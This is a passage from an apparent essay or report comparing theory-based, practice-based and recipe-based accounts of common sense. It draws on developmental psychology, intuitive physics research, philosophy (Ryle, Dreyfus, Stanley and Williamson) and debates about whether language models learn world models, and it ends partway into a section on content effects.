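Children's memory of their own beliefs develops similarly. Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box, let them find pencils inside, and asked what they had thought was in it before they opened it. Many three-year-olds said pencils. If children simply observed their own minds, this question should be much easier than one about somebody else's mistake. Their difficulty makes more sense if they lack the idea of a false belief and so can't apply it to anyone, including themselves.

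Virginia Slaughter and Gopnik came closer to testing whether the pieces of the theory depend on each other. In 1996 they trained some three-year-olds on questions about desire and perception, without mentioning false beliefs. These children then did better on false-belief tasks than others who had practiced an unrelated number task. If children had a separate rule for each kind of question, this training should not have helped them with false beliefs. The result is only moderately strong evidence, because practice in talking about minds may help with any question about them. But it is the pattern of shared revision that Davies asked for, which correct answers at a single age could not show.

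### Simulating objects and people

A theory need not consist of laws. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people have something like a video game's physics engine, the software that works out how objects will move. To judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, a person roughly estimates where each block is and mentally runs the scene forward. Because she can't see the positions exactly, she does this several times from slightly different starting points. If the stack falls in most of the runs, she says it will probably fall.

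Battaglia and colleagues showed people computer-generated towers and asked whether they would fall or, in other tasks, which way they would fall. Some towers contained blocks of two different weights. In another task, people judged which color of block was more likely to end up on the floor if something bumped the table. The researchers then compared these judgments with their model's estimates for the same scenes. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* reports that a single model fit the data from five tasks and reproduced several illusions. For example, a tower that is only just balanced looks to people as if it is about to fall. The model gives the same wrong answer because a tiny error in a block's estimated position makes such a tower collapse in most runs.

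One model covered all five tasks, which is more important than how well it did on any of them. A rule that tall towers fall might predict many of the answers about stability, but it would not help with the bumped table. A simulation contains a few general facts about weight, friction and contact and applies them to any arrangement of objects. Weakening gravity in the engine would change its predictions about every tower at once, as changing one number did for the falling objects.

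Ullman and colleagues (2017) note that these game engines are only approximate, designed to run efficiently on a limited part of everyday physics and to look natural, whether or not the numbers are right. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to the liquids that gave Hayes so much trouble by treating a liquid as a collection of particles, and it cites early evidence that this also captures people's judgments about sand. It leaves open whether people switch to a cruder kind of reasoning when a simulation becomes too demanding. A good fit to people's judgments also does not prove that people simulate at all. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* observes that rules could be about as general if they describe physical behavior found in many different situations.

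If people do simulate, they can have systematic knowledge without being able to state it. A person can watch an imagined tower fall without knowing any rule about when towers fall. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* gives the example of people who can stack dishes elaborately in a drying rack but have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. As with grammar, their poor explanations are only weak evidence that they lack the knowledge.

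Robert Gordon in 1986 and Alvin Goldman in 1989 made a parallel argument about minds, that people predict each other mainly by using their own decision-making rather than a theory of how decisions work. To predict Nora, you imagine wanting the keys and having last seen them in the hall drawer, decide where you would look, and expect her to look there. You also have to set aside what you know about the kitchen, and failing to do so produces the same mistake that young children make.

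Goldman illustrated this with a question from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says that the second man is more upset, and it seems unlikely that they all know a law about near misses. They probably imagine being in his place. But this method works only if the two minds work in similar ways. That is a safe assumption for Nora and her brother but much less safe for Nora and a language model, so a model that predicts her well probably needs some knowledge of how people differ from it.

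### Errors that a simulation should not make

Someone who judges probabilities by simulating a scene can't consistently rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Suppose they imagine the scene 100 times, and in 45 of the runs a cannonball hits a ball, which then lands on the grass. The ball lands on the grass in all 45 of those runs and possibly in others, so they should rate that event as at least as likely as both events together.

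People do this in some verbal puzzles, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's original example, 85% of participants thought that Linda, a politically active woman, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) looked for the same error with moving objects. Sixty participants watched clips, each about 0.7 seconds long, of a pink sphere dropping toward a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across. Eight scenes appeared twice, some mirrored the second time, with other scenes in between. On one showing, participants estimated how likely it was that the sphere would end up on the grass. On the other, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

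The average estimate was 37.4% for the single event and 44.7% for the two events together. On average across the eight scenes, 72% of participants rated the two together as more likely than the single event, which is impossible. No participant reported noticing that scenes had come up twice. People may have taken "and" to mean "or", or read the question as asking what would happen if the cannonball hit, so Ludwin-Peery and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people and three different wordings. They concluded that these misreadings did not explain the effect, and found it again in a third experiment with different scenes.

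*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports further errors of this type. People often lost track of which object was which and often predicted physical events in the wrong order. These errors are hard to explain if people keep a record of every object and simulate its motion step by step. The conjunction error is less general, though. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found it in some new kinds of scene but not in others.

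Bass and colleagues (2022) reply that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant, because simulating everything takes too much effort. This could produce the fallacy. The question about the grass mentions only the sphere, so some people may leave out the cannonball and imagine the sphere dropping into the hole. The longer question also mentions the cannonball, which prompts people to include the main thing that could make the sphere miss the hole.

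The reply is plausible, and it preserves the idea that people simulate. But it makes simulation less attractive as a theory, because two questions about the same scene no longer draw on the same runs. The simulation engine may be systematic, but the process that chooses its inputs could well be a recipe, such as "imagine the things the question mentions".

A similar dispute arose over whether people predict others by simulating their minds. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that people who hear about this setup don't expect that result. If they used their own decision-making to predict the shoppers' choices, they should get it right, since their decision-making presumably has the same quirk. A mistaken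 theory of how people choose explains the error better. Defenders of simulation can answer that imagining a table of stockings is different from standing in front of one, so the simulation started from the wrong input. That may be true, but simulation is difficult to test if its defenders can attribute any wrong prediction to the input.

### From predicting text to modeling the world

The theory view of language models starts from their training. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality behind it. His example was a detective novel whose last page has the words "the culprit is", followed by a name. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot, including who was where and who had a reason to lie.

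The argument from new cases also applies to language models. A user can type any of the 288 questions about the staked plant, and most of them have probably never appeared in print. Since a network can't store every answer it will need, it has to work some of them out. Storing the behavior of 17 items and a few ways they combine takes much less room than storing a separate rule for each combination, and the difference grows with every subject that uses the same facts. If stopping time matters for glasses, helmets and knees, a component that represents it improves predictions about all three, and training strengthens whatever improves predictions.

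Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that current models have learned structure of this kind, at least for grammar. In their view, a system trained on strings of words can represent more than strings of words, just as children who learn language from sounds can represent more than sounds. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal activity and found that its output depended on how the phrases in a sentence fit together. Some of the model representations of this structure were abstract enough to apply across languages.

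Their most useful example for testing Sutskever's argument is how English forms yes-or-no questions. Turning "the dog will bark" into a question means moving "will" to the front. A learner could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules differ on "the dog that can swim will bark", where the first wrongly produces "can the dog that swim will bark?" Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2018 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks of an older type on data that fit both rules, and the networks learned the wrong rule. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the right one.

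This shows that a network can get past a shallow rule without being given the correct one. But a good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee that it will, because both groups of networks fit the same data. Showing that a model of the world would help a network is therefore not enough to conclude that the network learned one. At least three things have to be true: the theory must predict the training text noticeably better than the recipes do, training must be able to find the theory, and the network must not reach nearly the same score in a simpler way.

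The theory's advantage over the recipe can be very small, as with the falling objects. The patched recipe is wrong about 13 of the 100 drops, but none of these is among the 55 easy ones. If people write about each easy drop ten times as often as each of the others, the recipe is wrong in only 13 cases out of 595, or about 2%. A network that already has the recipe therefore gains very little from replacing it with the theory. Defenders can answer that 2% of an enormous amount of text is still a lot of corrections, and that each correction matters more if the same knowledge helps elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on the text and the training, and no general argument can settle it. Even in the detective novel, a network can find the culprit fairly often by naming someone who has not been a suspect so far.

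In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of systems that learn to predict what they will observe next. They accept the theory-theory of child development, but argue that a system can learn to predict without finding reusable mechanisms. It can instead learn combinations of mechanisms without separating them. If every training example that moves a shape to the left also moves it down, a system can store "left and down" as a single operation, predict every example perfectly, and still fail when a shape moves down and then rotates.

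To avoid this, Baek and colleagues built a system called NEO that has to explain each change as a sequence of simple operations, and rewarded it for short sequences. They also required every intermediate step to correspond to something observable, because otherwise NEO tended to learn shortcuts it could not reuse. They tested it by having it work out the operations from one example and apply them to another. They report that NEO could recombine what it had learned into new sequences, longer than any in its training.

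NEO shows that the right constraints help a network find reusable parts, but not that language models lack such parts. Baek and colleagues worked with simple non-verbal observations and a far smaller range of examples than language models see. Varied text may impose some of the same constraints, because it often mentions moving left without moving down. Futrell and Mahowald accept that whether a particular model has learned such a system is an empirical question, and that models' representations don't always generalize as people's do. They add that a model may answer explicit questions about grammar with an entirely different system from the one it uses to write ordinary sentences. The same could be true of physics, so a model might have a good theory of falling objects but not use it to produce its explanations.

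## The view that common sense is a body of practices

A weak chess player could learn by heart every rule, maxim and trick that a strong player could teach him and still play badly. Gilbert Ryle (1945) used this example in *Knowing How and Knowing That* against philosophers who thought that people act intelligently by consulting truths they have in mind. Being able to state a rule is different from being able to follow it, and Ryle thought that the ability to follow it comes first.

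Philosophers with this view hold that everyday knowledge consists mostly of skills, habits and special-purpose rules. They think people carry soup, wait in line and calm a crying child without drawing on a theory, even a tacit one. Someone may later write a theory of these activities, much as a linguist may write a grammar of a language people already speak.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's main argument is that the opposing view would require an endless series of steps:

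1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for it, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it well or badly. A chess player may think of a maxim that has nothing to do with the position on the board.
3. So considering the rule intelligently requires an earlier act, in which the person considers a rule about which rules to consider.
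4. The same is true of that earlier act and of every act before it.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of earlier acts, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any either.

He adds a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about applying what one knows. Suppose a pupil accepts that Nora will look where she believes her keys are, and that she believes they are in the hall drawer, but doesn't see that she will look in the hall drawer. The teacher tells him that if the first two statements are true, the third is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't draw the conclusion. Giving him another statement connecting them won't help, because he lacks the ability to move from some facts to others.

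The regress is not enough to establish the practice view, however. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes only that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions. This leaves open how much of common sense consists of such skills.

Ryle's regress argument also concerns acts of considering a rule, whereas the states in Evans's account produce a speaker's understanding without such acts. Ryle dismisses appeals to implicit knowledge as a "shuffle", because a fool could have the knowledge and not know how to use it. This objection works against maxims stored in memory until someone applies them, but not against a state whose role is to produce the right judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against restating his argument in terms of inner states, since he didn't accept that picture of the mind. A language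 model's weights also turn input into output without any act of consulting a rule, so the regress argument can't show whether those weights amount to a theory.

### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, a woman who knows how to swim knows that a particular way of moving is a way for her to swim. She must also grasp this fact in a practical way, and someone who has only read about swimming does not.

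Stanley and Williamson's "Knowing How" argues that Ryle's regress depends on two claims that can't both be true in the sense he needs. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it. This holds only for things people do on purpose, since people don't use know-how to digest food. The second is that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact considers that fact. If considering is something people do on purpose, this is false, because a person can open a door by turning the knob while thinking about something else. If considering isn't done on purpose, the first claim doesn't apply to it and the regress stops.

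Stanley added in a 2011 book that automatic mechanisms can apply the facts a person knows. *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that this doesn't adequately explain skillful action. If both chess players know the same maxims, the difference in their skill seems to lie in the mechanisms rather than in the facts they know. Stanley can answer that the weak player doesn't grasp the maxims in the practical way, but then this practical grasp explains much of what Ryle used skill to explain.

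Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that H.M., a patient with amnesia who could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember trying it before. This looks like skill without factual knowledge. But Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer pointed out in 2013 that H.M. needed to hear the instructions again each time, so he relied on a fact about what to do. Both sides seem partly right, since practice improved something that the instructions didn't supply.

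This dispute matters less than it may seem to the choice between a theory and recipes. Someone could know a thousand facts of the form "this is a way to do that", each useful for a single task, and still lack anything like Evans's 20 states that combine. And even if Stanley and Williamson are right, stating a fact correctly doesn't show that the speaker grasps it in the practical way.

### What lies beneath a practice

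Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and longtime critic of artificial intelligence, extended this kind of argument to common sense as a whole. In a 1980 essay, "Holism and Hermeneutics", he distinguished *theoretical holism* from *practical holism*. On both views, things make sense only against a background. A banknote, for example, is money only against a background of prices, wages and shops. The two views differ on what this background consists of.

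In *Being-in-the-World*, a commentary on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus (1991) returns to the theoretical version and traces it to Plato, Descartes and Husserl. Theoretical holists accept that people depend on shared practices but think that a system of beliefs underlies those practices. They hold that any knowledge in a practice must rest on implicit beliefs and that tacit rules must generate any skill. Practical holists think that nothing underlies the practices, which people learn by growing up among others who have them.

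One of Dreyfus's favorite examples was the distance people keep when they talk. They stand closer in a noisy bar, farther from someone with a cough, and closer in some countries than in others. Few people could say what distance they keep. A theoretical holist would say they have beliefs about proper distances, and further beliefs about noise and coughs. Dreyfus thought they instead have a skill, which they picked up from the people around them, and feel uneasy when the distance is wrong.

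Dreyfus complains that people who explain the mind this way have always fallen back on tacit knowledge. It is easy to credit someone with a belief that would produce whatever she does well, but it is just as easy to redescribe any belief as a skill. The tests of learning, loss and revision only partly settle which description is right. If a woman moves abroad, gets used to standing closer to her colleagues, and at once stands closer to people in shops and at parties too, a single state probably lies behind all of these habits, but we can't tell from this whether to call it a belief or a skill. Practical holism is therefore compatible with a good deal of systematic connection between habits.

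In some passages of *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last year and a half of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that a child comes to believe a whole system of propositions, and that all testing of claims takes place within such a system. In others, he writes that giving reasons comes to an end in a way of acting. He remarks that children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs, rather than learning that books and armchairs exist.

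These passages are consistent if the system isn't a set of conclusions drawn from evidence. A woman who gets up from her chair without checking that she has two feet shows her certainty by doing so. This counts against the idea that children acquire all their common sense by testing hypotheses, as Gopnik and Wellman's young scientists do. But it doesn't suggest that each certainty is independent of the others.

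Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought common sense was much less unified. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that it includes "multitudes of life-learned rules and exceptions". For example, birds can fly, unless they are penguins, or dead, or in a cage, or have their feet stuck in cement. Unlike Dreyfus, he expected researchers could eventually program all these rules and exceptions.

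The bird stuck in cement is an awkward case for Minsky. Hardly anyone has learned an exception about birds and cement, yet everyone sees at once that the bird can't take off. People seem to work this out from what cement does and what a bird has to do to fly. Minsky allowed rules to interact, but the more freely they combine, the more they resemble a theory.

The practice view therefore includes two different ideas. Minsky's rules are close to what this report calls recipes, while the skills that interested Ryle and Dreyfus are more flexible. Ryle contrasts drill with training. A circus seal learns a trick by drill and can perform it perfectly without intelligence. A recruit trained to read maps also learns what a mistake is and how to correct it, so he can keep improving without his teacher.

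### Paying in a shop

A woman puts bread and milk on a counter. The cashier asks for $3.60, she hands him a five-dollar bill, and he gives her $1.40 and a receipt. Neither has to think about what the other believes, because she knows what cashiers do and he knows what customers do.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson called a routine like this a *script* in 1977. A script specifies the roles, objects and usual order of events, which lets people fill gaps in a story. If a man orders a hamburger and later leaves a tip, readers assume he ate the hamburger.

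José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2003 that philosophers greatly overestimate how often people explain each other's behavior by beliefs and desires. Scripts and roles are enough in shops and restaurants. In repeated dealings, people can often rely on an even simpler rule, such as cooperating with anyone who cooperated last time. They have to remember what the other person did, but not work out why.

Suppose, however, that the cashier gives the woman $16.40. That is the correct change for a twenty, so she concludes that he thinks she gave him one. She can now predict things she hasn't seen. He has probably put her five in with the twenties, and if nobody notices, his drawer will be $15 short at the end of the day. A script might include a line about wrong change, such as "tell the cashier", but it would need many more lines to cover what happens to the drawer.

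Bermúdez accepts that people reason about beliefs and desires when routines break down. He argues that they do this less often than philosophers had assumed, and he is probably right. But rare use doesn't show that people lack a theory, just as drivers may know what to do in a skid even though most seldom use that knowledge.

Daniel Hutto goes further in *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008). He argues that people don't need a theory even to explain actions by reasons, because they learn to do this from stories. Little Red Riding Hood brings food to the cottage because she wants to help her grandmother, and gets into trouble because she believes the wolf is her grandmother. Children who hear many such stories, and talk about them with adults, learn how beliefs and desires fit together in a person's reasons. Hutto adds that asking someone why they did something is often the most reliable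 way to find out.

This account plausibly explains where the ability comes from, but it explains less about what form the ability takes. A child could learn a hundred plots from a hundred stories, or learn a general connection between what people believe and what they do. The second would be very close to a theory, even though nobody taught it as one. The same two possibilities exist for a language model, which is trained on far more stories than any child hears but has no adult to discuss them with.

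### The craft and its stated theory

Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, proposes that folk psychology is a craft, at which ordinary people are virtuosos. He distinguishes this craft from people's theory of it, which he calls an ideology and which may well be false. A baker might make excellent bread and attribute its quality to the phases of the moon, and refuting that explanation would not show that anything is wrong with the bread. This distinction weakens Churchland's attack on folk psychology, since the craft could survive even if everything people say about it were wrong.

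Dennett treats naive physics in the same way. In an example from the University of Hong Kong's *Dennett’s Response to Eliminativism*, people jump back when spilled water runs toward the edge of a table, but stay put if the table has a lip to catch it. Everyday expectations fail for a siphon, where water climbs through a tube over the rim of a container and then runs down the other side.

People can catch a ball without being able to describe how they do it. When they run to catch a high ball, they control how the angle of their gaze changes as the ball moves. Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported in 2010 that most people couldn't describe this change, and that some confidently chose descriptions that would have guaranteed a miss if followed.

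A study of child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, shows the same thing with arithmetic. Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann (1985) posed as customers and asked five children, aged 9 to 15, for prices and change. The children got 98% of these problems right. Later they got 74% right on similar word problems and 37% on sums given without any context. A twelve-year-old worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by adding the price of one to the price of three, 105 + 35 = 140. When he multiplied 35 by 4 on paper, he carried the 2 from 4 × 5 = 20, added it to the 3 before multiplying, and got 200.

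With only five children, the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large. It supports the view that knowledge can belong to one activity and be unavailable in others. It doesn't support Minsky's idea of a mass of separate rules, because the boy combined prices he knew rather than recalling a memorized price for every number of coconuts. His skill was systematic within the market, even though he couldn't use it on paper.

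### How practices cope with new cases

Davis's question about the cobweb is a problem for this view, since hardly anyone has practiced tying up plants with cobwebs. A defender of the view can reply that skills extend beyond the cases in which people learned them. A good driver, for example, can handle an unfamiliar road because it resembles roads she has driven.

Jacob Browning's 2021 essay *Making Common Sense* describes how this might work in a neural network. A network that drives on highways learns which visual patterns require braking or steering, and ignores details such as the colors of the cars. It may have no representation of a deer, but if one appears, the network will hopefully treat it as an obstacle and brake. Browning acknowledges that such systems have a kind of tunnel vision, because they don't represent differences that were too rare to matter in training.

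The reply works as long as similar-looking cases call for similar responses. Suppose the woman from the shop comes to an unattended farm stand with eggs at $3 a box and a tin for the money. She has never seen such a stand before but puts $3 in the tin, perhaps because it reminds her of a parking meter. On another day there are two tins, one for donations to a dog shelter. The tins look alike, but she knows that putting $3 in the shelter's tin doesn't pay for the eggs, because the farmer won't get the money. To know this, she has to understand what paying is for, which she can't learn from how the tin looks.

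A defender could answer that she also has practice with collection tins. This may be true, but if any success in a new case can be credited to some earlier practice, the view no longer predicts anything. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify beforehand which practices a person will draw on, and therefore which new cases she will get wrong. Ryle sets a demanding standard for knowledge. He imagines someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. If she then learns how far along the road Nettlebed is from Henley but can't work out its distance from Oxford, Ryle thinks she no longer really knows the distance she recited. He calls this museum possession, as opposed to workshop possession, in which a person can use the fact to solve other problems. In practice, testing for workshop possession is very close to testing for systematic understanding, whether or not one calls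 what passes the test a theory.

### Having the words without the practice

The practice view leads to two opposite conclusions about language models. One is that models have learned how people talk about a practice without taking part in it. Browning and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for this in *AI and the limits of language* (2022). They accept that models have learned some real skills, including how to explain jokes and solve word problems. But they think that language carries only a small part of what people know, and that people rely on a nonlinguistic grasp of the world to understand each other's sentences. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence, however long it is trained.

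They compare models to students who pick up a professor's jargon without knowing what it means. Explaining a concept is different from using it, and they cite models that could explain long division but couldn't do it, or could explain which words are offensive but then used them. They also write that models have an attention span of roughly a paragraph. These were fair criticisms of models around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Current models can do long division and keep track of book-length texts, so neither limit was inherent to learning from text.

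Another of LeCun's examples also failed. In a January 2022 interview, he predicted that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 easily answered questions like this about a year later. LeCun has not changed his general view. He told an audience in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence requires a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He has a stake in the question because he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

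Failed predictions about what models can answer don't refute the whole verdict, because part of it isn't about answers. In *AI with Common Sense*, Bauer (2024) distinguishes eight meanings of "common sense". One is a stock of shared knowledge to reason from, which is where he places most AI research. Another is the communal sense that lets people attend to things together and guides how they treat each other. A model could have most of the shared knowledge without any of the communal sense. In *Personhood and AI* (2024), Browning similarly argues that being a person depends more on responding to norms and answering for what one does than on solving common-sense puzzles, and that language models fall short of this.

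He may be right, but it doesn't follow that a model's grasp of a practice is shallow. A historian can understand how people bought bread in ancient Rome mostly from texts, without ever having done it. Browning and LeCun could reply that she has bought bread elsewhere and can build on that, whereas a model has no practice to build on. That difference is real, but whether it matters for a particular question depends on how much of the relevant knowledge people have written down. If this is right, models should do worst on things people often do but seldom describe, such as judging by feel when a screw is about to strip. They should do much better on paying in shops, which people have described many times. This claim is narrower than Browning and LeCun's but easier to test.

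### Success without a written theory

The opposite conclusion is that language models vindicate the practice view. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense, as Hayes had proposed, with limited success. Language models then learned to answer everyday questions without anyone giving them a theory, which might suggest that none was needed.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart anticipated this argument in 1988. They suggested that the success of neural networks might show that people act intelligently in the world without having a theory of it. Browning is close to this position in his 2021 essay, where he describes common sense as the know-how that lets people get by normally and expects general intelligence to turn out to be a bundle of skills. He is more optimistic there than in the essay he wrote with LeCun a year later, partly because he was writing about networks that connect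 words to images.

The argument is good against anyone who thought a machine could have common sense only if programmers wrote the theory first. Beyond that it is weak, because a model that nobody gave a theory may have acquired one in training, just as Ahuja and colleagues' networks learned the right rule for forming questions without being given it. Even *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, which argues that statistics do amount to understanding, holds that much of intelligence requires a theory of mind.

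Another difficulty is that language models learn from text written by people, who may have used a theory of objects or minds when they decided what to write. A model that reproduced the patterns in their writing could succeed without a theory of its own, and we couldn't infer from its success whether the writers had one. Similarly, a fisherman can plan his week using a printed tide table without knowing anything about gravity. His success doesn't show that people can predict tides without a theory, since whoever calculated the table used one.

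## The view that people reason by recipe too

Some researchers think that people also reason largely by recipe. The people whose writing trains language models may not have had a theory of glasses and keys comparable to the theory of tides behind a tide table. If people do reason this way, irrelevant details affect their answers much as they affect a model's, so errors of this kind don't show that models lack something people have.

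The disagreement about people is much older than language models. It goes back to studies of why students get simple physics questions wrong.

### Curved tubes and tossed balls

A ball that rolls out of a flat spiral tube travels in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many people, including physics students, draw a path that keeps curving. Alfonso Caramazza and Michael McCloskey argued that these people have a theory of motion, though an outdated one. In this theory, whatever sets an object moving gives it an *impetus*, an internal force that keeps it going and gradually fades, and a curved tube gives the ball a curved impetus.

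McCloskey (1983), in *Intuitive Physics*, compared people's beliefs about motion to a theory that scholars held in the three centuries before Newton. In *Naive Theories of Motion*, a chapter published the same year, he concluded that people acquire very well developed theories of motion from experience. If he was right, people's mistakes about motion are systematic, because one false idea produces the same kind of error about many different objects.

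The education researcher Andrea diSessa thinks people have many small pieces of knowledge. In his history of research on how students' concepts change, he uses the example of a ball tossed straight up. A physicist explains the whole flight with one force, gravity, which slows the ball to a stop at the top and then speeds it up on the way down. Students often add a second force from the hand. They think this force is stronger than gravity at first, weakens until the two balance at the top, and is weaker than gravity on the way down.

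That sounds like McCloskey's impetus theory, but diSessa sees several separate ideas in it: a stronger influence overcomes a weaker one, effects die away, and equal influences balance. He calls these ideas *p-prims*, short for phenomenological primitives. The tossed-ball problem happens to call up several at once, and another problem may call up different ones. diSessa (2002) argues that p-prims are more precise than most proposals about how students' ideas change, and that they hold up against detailed records of students' reasoning.

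A 1986 study by Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander helps to decide between the two accounts. They asked college students about water leaving a coiled hose and a ball leaving a tube. Someone who believes in curved impetus should expect the water to keep curving after it leaves the hose. The students did better with the water than with the ball, and getting the water right didn't help them with the ball. McCloskey could reply that they remembered seeing water come out of a hose and set their theory aside. But people who correct a theory should apply the correction to related cases, and these students didn't apply it to the ball.

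Changes with age are harder to interpret. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes. Children may form an impetus theory at school age that some later give up, but a child who picked up a single rule, such as "things keep moving the way they were moving", would show the same pattern.

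*Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* describes interviews in which people solving motion problems said that they acted out the situation in their minds rather than deducing the answer from a theory. These reports aren't strong evidence by themselves, because people can use a theory without being aware of it. Stronger evidence is that people acted out the situation differently when the researchers portrayed it differently.

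The most direct tests have asked children what they mean by "force". In a study published in 2002, Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou interviewed 105 Greek children, from preschool to ninth grade, showing them drawings of objects and asking whether a force was acting on each one. Some children thought of force as something inside big or heavy objects, and others as something that objects acquire when they move. Nearly nine in ten children seemed to apply one of seven such meanings consistently.

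diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, followed the same procedure closely with American students and didn't find this consistency. When they added new situations, students changed their answers in response to features that the seven meanings leave out. They concluded that the students' ideas were not chaotic, but were not strongly systematic either. They also argued that researchers had never properly defined "coherent" and "fragmented", which makes it easier for both sides to claim success.

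Later studies differ on how consistent people's ideas about force are. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (Clark and colleagues, 2013) explains that earlier work had found differences between every city and country it compared, both in how consistent students were and in which meanings of force they favored. Its own study of two Turkish cities found no difference between them, but found differences by grade and field of study. Consistency therefore seems to depend on who people are and what they have studied. It would be a mistake to criticize a language model for lacking one coherent theory of force on the assumption that people have one.

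### Explaining a zipper

People also overestimate how much they can explain. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding and then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

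People rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain them. Most people know that pulling a zipper's slider joins its teeth, but far fewer can say that the slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth fits into the hollow of the next. Adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their understanding of devices, according to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004). The illusion of understanding is therefore not just general overconfidence.

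People's high ratings of their own understanding may come partly from an ambiguous question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People who rate their understanding of zippers highly may likewise mean that they can use one. That would make the result less embarrassing, but people would still be using zippers without knowing the mechanism.

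Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, proposes that people have only a skeleton of expectations about how things work. They build a fuller theory on the spot when they need one, and rely on experts for the rest. This seems to describe most people better than either a complete theory or a pile of rules does. It also means that a person who explains why a glass survives a fall onto carpet may have thought of the explanation only when someone asked. But zippers are hard to explain, and someone who can't explain one may still have a good general grasp of falling objects.

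### Knowing a rule and following it

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran the experiments in which people who could state the rule for even numbers still called 798 odd. According to Barncard (2013), the belief that 400 is a better even number appeared regardless of formal education. Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that people misjudged 798 even with unlimited time. Participants often refused to count scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, as triangles. A sizeable minority thought an equilateral triangle was more of a triangle than others.

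Lupyan concluded that people only approximate rules like this and never completely ignore the particular example. In the publisher's announcement, *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (Medical Xpress, 2013), he says the real puzzle is how people ever overcome such limits. That seems the right puzzle, because people can correctly classify 48,316, which most have never seen, so they must be using something like the rule. The errors with 798 show that its first two digits interfere with the rule, not that people lack it.

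When a detail that should make no difference changes people's answers, psychologists call this a *content effect*. A well-known example uses Peter Wason's puzzle, in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to check an "if-then" rule. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox reported that none of their participants solved a version about letters and numbers, but nearly three-quarters solved a version with the same logical form about whether beer drinkers were old enough to drink.

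### The coffee and the stew

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for content effects in people's and language models' everyday reasoning about causes. They wrote 433 problems in the style of an existing test called EWoK. Each problem describes a short series of events with a word or phrase missing, and offers two ways to fill the gap. The missing text is either the outcome or part of what led to it.

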